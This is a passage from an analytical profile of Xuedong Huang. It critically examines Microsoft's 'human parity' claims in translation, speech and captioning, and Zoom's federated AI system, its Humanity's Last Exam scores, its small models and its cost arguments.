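The system used dual learning, which trains a Chinese-to-English model and an English-to-Chinese model together. The first translates a Chinese sentence and the second translates it back. The closer the result is to the original, the larger the first model's reward, so the pair can learn from untranslated Chinese text. The system also revised its first draft in a second pass. The final version chose among candidate translations from nine models.

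In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, published within months, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) tested the same translations differently. They asked professional translators to choose between the human and machine versions, sometimes of single sentences and sometimes of whole articles. Some judged which version conveyed the Chinese better, and others saw only the English and judged which was better written. The table shows the number of votes, excluding ties.

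| Question | Unit | Human better | Machine better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Sentence | 86 | 103 |
| Meaning | Article | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of English | Sentence | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of English | Article | 99 | 44 |

The translators showed no significant preference when they judged the meaning of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result. In the other three rows, they significantly preferred the human version. An article about an app shows why context matters. The human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine, which translated each sentence separately, gave it three different names. Each name might be acceptable on its own, but together they would confuse a reader.

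The sample was small, and the translators often disagreed with one another. Still, they preferred the human English even when judging one sentence at a time, as the third row shows, which is a problem for the parity claim even without the argument about context. Microsoft's raters had scored only meaning.

Hassan and colleagues had not claimed that their result applied to other subjects or languages. Huang accepted the main limitation in 2019, stressing that the result was for single sentences and that people do better when they can see a whole paragraph. But in the same answer he described the system as "better than professional people on the same task", which the paper had expressly not claimed.

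Huang is one of the paper's 24 authors, who are again listed alphabetically after the first. He says he and his colleagues set a five-year target and brought in Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, and that the teams met the target in less than a year. Arul Menezes, who ran the translation team, helped lead the project.

### Questions and captions

CoQA, a test from Stanford, gives a system a passage and a series of linked questions. For example, "How old was he when he retired?" might follow "Who founded Microsoft?", and the system has to work out who "he" is. The score measures how many words an answer shares with answers that people gave. Microsoft's system scored 89.4 in 2019, against 88.8 for people. The system built on BERT, a language model from Google. Huang gave most of the credit to the Beijing researchers, with his own group in a supporting role.

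The captioning test, nocaps, includes many objects missing from the standard captioned training images. In *VIVO*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2020) first trained their system to connect objects in pictures with their names, which needs only lists of labels, and then taught it to write sentences. It scored 86.6 on CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches captions by several people. A single person's captions scored 85.3 against the others. The comparison favours the system because the researchers trained it to raise its CIDEr score, while the people were just describing the pictures. People still scored higher on SPICE, which compares the objects and relationships mentioned. Huang ran the Azure group that offered the technology to customers, but he is not an author of the paper.

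### Whose speech does it recognise?

In a 2020 Stanford study, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate across the five systems was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates for both groups, 27% and 15%, but the gap was still large.

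The researchers traced the problem mainly to the sound models. The systems made more errors for Black speakers even when both groups said the same phrases, which suggests that the training recordings contained too little speech from Black speakers. Huang responded to the study on LinkedIn. His 2017 post had already listed accents and speaking styles with little training data among the problems still unsolved despite parity on Switchboard.

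Such systems now do more and are easier to obtain. In January 2026, well after Huang had left, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech-to-text model that anyone may use and modify. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews AI tools, ran it on a Mac with a single command. VibeVoice also labels who is speaking, a task Zweig had listed as unfinished in 2016.

### One model for text, sight and sound

Each of the parity results came from a system built for one kind of task. Huang wanted to combine these abilities in what he called "integrative AI". His plan, XYZ-code, covered text in one language (X), sound and images (Y), and multiple languages (Z). A single model would represent all three in the same numerical form, so that the English word "dog", its Chinese equivalent and a photograph of a dog would have similar values. The model could then apply what it learned from plentiful English text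 to a language with few recordings or translations.

Huang made the case for this approach in his 2021 interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society. He argued that speech, language and vision have a lot in common, and expected computer vision to progress as speech recognition had. He also cited research on the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga of Leicester University had argued that, contrary to earlier thinking, the human hippocampus does not store different memories in separate groups of neurons. Huang took this as support for models that combine several kinds of input. Overlapping memories in the brain are weak evidence about how to train software. The practical argument is stronger, because shared training can make up for scarce data, which had been Huang's problem since Edinburgh.

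## What has he done at Zoom, and where does he think AI is heading?

Huang runs Zoom's AI work, which combines the company's own small language models with larger ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In December 2025 a research system of this kind twice set the record on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, but single models from other companies soon beat each record. He has since argued that a business with a specific task should care less about having the largest model and more about finishing the task cheaply.

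### Joining Zoom

Huang announced his move to Zoom on Twitter, according to 21CTO's *How Huang Xuedong’s Team Achieved Human-Level Speech Recognition at Microsoft*, and started in June 2023. A year later, in *Zoom Leadership*, a company-sponsored interview, he told McClure (2024) that generative AI gave companies a chance to rebuild their products around AI instead of "bolting" it onto old ones.

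In the same interview he said that he had "conceived and pushed our AI strategy", but its central idea predated his arrival. Zoom (2023) was already promoting a "federated approach to AI" on 27 March, when it announced that it would use OpenAI's technology alongside its own models. It added Anthropic's Claude in May, also before Huang joined. Its assistant at the time, Zoom IQ, summarised chat threads and drafted messages and emails. By his own account, Huang then helped to recruit staff and worked with other executives to turn the plan into products. He doesn't run all of Zoom's engineering, which Zoom lists under another executive, Velchamy Sankarlingam.

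Zoom launched its main AI product, AI Companion, on 5 September 2023, at no extra charge for paying customers. It summarises meetings, drafts messages and answers questions about what people said. Customers had been trying some of these features since early June, so much of the work must have started before Huang joined. By March 2024 over half a million customers had switched on meeting summaries. Zoom has since renamed the assistant ZoomMate.

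### The dispute over customer data

In early August 2023, two months after Huang joined Zoom, users noticed that a revision to its terms of service from earlier that year appeared to let the company train AI on the content of their meetings. Smita Hashim, then the chief product officer, replied that Zoom would not use audio, video or chat to train AI without customers' consent. Many people were still unhappy, partly because a meeting's host could consent on behalf of everyone present. On 11 August Zoom changed the terms again and ruled out using such content to train its own or anyone else's models. Eric Yuan, the founder and chief executive, blamed an internal process failure.

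Hashim and Yuan gave the main public answers. Huang repeated the commitment that November in a note to a chart, writing that Zoom did not train its models on customer data and that the meetings in his benchmark were the company's own.

### How federated AI works

Federated AI is Zoom's name for combining its own models with those of other companies. It is not federated learning, which trains one model on data held in many places. Huang (2023), in *Zoom CTO deep dive*, described a system that used Zoom's own language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 2. It handles a request such as "summarise this meeting" in three steps:

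1. A cheap model that suits the task writes a first version.
2. A program called the Z-scorer estimates how good that version is.
3. If the score is too low, a more advanced model improves the first version.

The system saves money because it rarely needs the third step. Suppose, using invented prices, that the cheap model costs 1 cent per summary, the advanced one costs a dollar, and scoring costs almost nothing. If 5 summaries in 100 need the advanced model, then 100 summaries cost $1 for the first versions and $5 for the improvements, or $6 in total, compared with $100 for using the advanced model every time. The scorer has to be accurate, because customers get poor summaries if it is too lenient and most of the saving disappears if it is too strict.

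Huang reported a similar saving for meeting summaries in 32 languages other than English, with Zoom's system reaching 97% of GPT-4's quality for less than 6% of the cost. Part of the method was to translate each transcript into English and give the model both versions, since most language models had learned mainly from English. He presented GPT-4 as a stand-in for Microsoft's rival product, Copilot, but Copilot combined GPT-4 with other components, so the comparison did not test Copilot itself.

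By the following March, Huang was claiming better quality than GPT-4 as well as lower cost. In *Zoom’s federated AI approach delivers the best quality results* (2024), he described a test in which people chose the most accurate summary without knowing which system had written it. Zoom's system made over 20% fewer errors than GPT-4 in meeting recaps and 60% fewer in lists of next steps. Huang credited this to "Zoom LLM" in the text, but the caption to his chart shows that the system also used Claude 3, which Anthropic had released that month, so the test does not separate Zoom's contribution from Anthropic's.

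### Humanity's Last Exam

The same question of credit came up on a larger scale in December 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions, written by experts in dozens of subjects, because leading models already scored over 90% on popular older tests. OpenAI's o1, the best model when the test launched, scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, while human experts score about 90% in their own fields.

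Huang (2025) announced on 10 December, in *Zoom AI sets new state-of-the-art benchmark on Humanity's Last Exam*, that Zoom's system had scored 48.1%, beating the previous record of 45.8% set by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. He called the method "explore–verify–federate". Several models propose lines of reasoning, and the system pursues the most promising ones instead of writing out every possibility. The models then challenge and refine one another's work, and the system chooses an answer after a final check of all of it.

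Whereas Zoom had used federation in 2023 to avoid calling expensive models, the new system had them check each other. Huang acknowledged later that month that it suited work where reliability matters more than speed.

The record lasted only until the next day, 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, whose most powerful version, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 50.0%. Zoom then replaced GPT-5 with the standard GPT-5.2 in its own system, and on 29 December Huang (2025), in *Zoom AI*, announced a score of 53.0%. The exam's creators had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year, as Zoom's system did.

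He also reported a score of 76.3% on DeepSearchQA, a Google test that requires a system to search in many steps and compile a complete list of answers. Google's research agent had scored 66.1%.

### Whose result was it?

Critics objected that the ability belonged to other companies' models. Griffin (2026), in *Zoom AI smashes the world’s best AI models*, quotes Max Rumpf, an AI engineer, who complained that Zoom had "strung together API calls" (requests from one program to another) to models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Rumpf thought that combining models was smart and that most applications should do it, but he objected that Huang's tweet obscured who had trained them. Hongcheng Zhu, a developer, defended Zoom by comparing the exam to the data science contests on Kaggle, where winners routinely combine several models.

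Huang's blog post had been more open than Rumpf found his tweets. In it, he thanked OpenAI, Google and Anthropic by name and wrote that their work made Zoom's breakthroughs possible. On 29 December he added that Zoom's federation was "not just an ordinary ensemble" but a reasoning system that could adapt to different subjects and levels of difficulty.

Readers can use the scores to check how much the combination added. The scores in the table come from Huang's posts and from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which covers systems that can use tools such as web search.

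| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.8% |
| Zoom, using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.5% |
| Zoom, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 50.0% |

The first combination beat the better of its two models by 2.3 points, or about 58 questions. That lead was thin, because luck alone can move a score on a test of this size by about two points either way. The second combination's 7.2-point lead is much more convincing. On DeepSearchQA, the system beat the better of its two models by 17 points. Zoom's method evidently added something that neither model had alone.

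Still, Rumpf was right about where most of the ability came from. Huang labelled these results with the names of one OpenAI model and one Google model, and no Zoom model. Zoom's jump from 48.1% to 53.0% came after OpenAI released a better model. Some of the remaining gain may come from using more computing time on each question, since GPT-5.2 Pro does this too and scored 4.5 points more than the standard GPT-5.2. Huang did not publish the cost per question, which would help settle this.

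He also overstated what the result meant for customers. On 10 December he wrote that it had "immediate implications" for users, such as more accurate meeting summaries. But the system ran in a research environment, and according to a note on his later post, Zoom might still be testing some of the models for use in its products. A correct answer to a hard physics question is also weak evidence that a system will correctly record who agreed to do what in a meeting.

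### Where the exam stands now

The second record lasted until 5 February 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.1%. By 23 July Zoom's system was fourteenth on the company's own leaderboard. Claude Mythos Preview led with 64.7%, and two Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6 Thinking, had also overtaken Zoom. The leaderboard has no newer result from Zoom, so this ranking compares a 2025 system with 2026 models. A system that combined the newer models might do better.

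Records on this exam are easy to confuse because access to tools greatly affects scores. Live Science reported that the highest score on 12 February was 48.4%, by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while Zoom lists the same model at 53.4% with tools. Tools also create a risk of cheating, because copies of the questions are online. Zoom's leaderboard marks the systems, including Zoom's own, whose developers mention filtering out those pages.

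### Zoom's own models and the context layer

Zoom does have its own language models, but they are much smaller. VentureBeat's *Open, Closed, or Hybrid?* (2026) reproduces remarks from a 2025 conference, where Huang said that Zoom had trained a model of about 2 billion parameters "from the ground up", without distilling it from a larger one. (Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training, and distilling means training a small model to imitate a large one's answers.) He claimed that it outperformed every other model of its size and, once customised for a specific field, could beat the best model of any size.

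Zoom has also built on other companies' work. Huang told Meta, which develops the Llama models, that starting from an existing model let his teams focus on customers' needs "rather than building a model from scratch".

The small model also helps with privacy. Huang said in 2025 that some customers did not want their meetings to pass through several AI companies and "demanded a Zoom-only model". Zoom therefore offers two versions of its assistant, one that uses only its own model and a federated one, which he described as having the best quality. Customers who choose the Zoom-only version presumably give up some quality so that fewer companies receive their data.

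In October 2026 Zoom announced the Unified Context Layer at Zoomtopia, its annual customer conference. The layer is a shared memory for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. *AI is everywhere in Zoom product blitz* (Gillin, 2026) describes it as a graph that links people, topics and decisions and updates them in near real time. The layer draws on meetings, documents and connected business systems such as Salesforce, which keeps customer records.

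If a sales manager promised a client a revised quote by Friday, the layer would link the promise to the manager, the client and the earlier quote. An agent preparing the new quote could look up those links instead of rereading months of transcripts. Russell Dicker, Zoom's chief product officer, said that in internal tests the layer cut costs by 45% to 65% compared with agents that each work through the information themselves.

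That figure comes from Dicker. The layer is a company product rather than Huang's personal project, although it is part of the AI strategy he leads. It is also closer to what Rumpf had asked for, since he had argued that Zoom's users would care far more about finding things in their call transcripts than about Humanity's Last Exam.

### What he expected in 2017

In a July 2017 interview with ACM, Huang said he expected breakthroughs in perception, such as speech and vision, to come before breakthroughs in cognition, such as reasoning and acquiring knowledge. He was right about the order. His teams had announced their results in speech and image captioning by 2020, while the best model got only 8.3% on Humanity's Last Exam when the exam was released in 2025.

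He thought machine translation, although close, would "probably take some time to reach human quality". Eight months later, his own team announced human parity on Chinese news. That result held only for single sentences, so his caution was more justified than it seemed after the announcement.

He also compared general language understanding to a box that existing systems only partly filled, in the shape of a letter T. Search engines formed the broad, shallow bar and specialised chatbots the deep, narrow stem. He called filling the box "a fantastic research challenge" and gave no date for it. Large, general language models, the kind of system whose cost he now warns about, have since filled much of the box. A single model can now answer expert questions in dozens of subjects.

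His least successful forecast was that microphones and cameras would "finally free people from being tethered to computing devices". He had in mind systems such as Microsoft's Project Prague, which recognised hand gestures. Most office workers still sit at a screen with a keyboard. Huang later proposed a more modest idea, which he called "AUI", on an NVIDIA podcast that Black summarises in *Zoom’s AI-First Transformation to Boost Business Productivity, Collaboration*. It adds conversation to the usual windows and buttons.

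### Safety as fewer mistakes

In his March 2024 post, Huang used the words "AI safety" for the practical problem of language models making things up. Zoom had formed a "committee" of models, including Claude 3, Gemini and GPT-4, to reduce such errors and bias and to improve its own model. He reasoned that different models are unlikely to produce the same false statement, so a claim they agree on is more likely to be true.

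A simple calculation partly supports him. If three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can share its errors. If all three always failed on the same questions, the majority would still be wrong 10% of the time. Agreement between models is useful evidence about whether someone in a meeting agreed to a deadline, but it has little bearing on the larger worries often called "AI safety", such as whether people can keep control of very capable systems.

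### From conversation to completion

Huang set out his current view in an August 2026 talk, "From Conversation to Completion", to a Silicon Valley business club. TMTPost's *Zoom黄学东* reports his argument that the largest models are very powerful but use a great deal of computing because their developers design them for almost every kind of task. In his view, a company with one specific task may not need such a model every time. It can give a small language model further training for that task, known as post-training, and do the work for a small fraction of the cost. He told his audience that finding the cheapest and most efficient way to complete a task is a company's "moat", its protection against competitors.

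On the 2025 panel with Huang, Armand Ruiz of IBM reported similar savings, saying that smaller models had cut costs by about 96% on some tasks and performed better. Both men work for companies that sell such systems, but the claim is plausible because summarising meetings doesn't require most of the knowledge stored in a general model.

Whether it pays depends on volume. Suppose that post-training a small model costs $50,000, including the staff time, and that each request then costs 0.2 cents instead of 2 cents with a large model. The company saves 1.8 cents per request and recovers its money after about 2.8 million requests. Zoom can reach that number easily: AI Companion had already produced some four million summaries when Hashim spoke to Computer Weekly in its early months. A start-up with a thousand requests a day would need more than seven years. (Again, the prices are invented.)

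Large models will keep improving over seven years, or even one. A company that relies on a general model benefits from each new release without training anything, as Zoom did when GPT-5.2 came out. A general model can also take on tasks that nobody planned for, whereas a specialised model first needs suitable examples and a way to tell good results from bad ones. These are strong reasons to pay for the larger model when the work is varied, rare or very difficult.

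The "moat" is the weakest part of Huang's argument. Competitors can post-train small models too, so a lasting advantage would have to come from something they lack, such as better examples of the task. Zoom's most obvious source of examples is its customers' meetings, but since August 2023 it has promised not to train on them.
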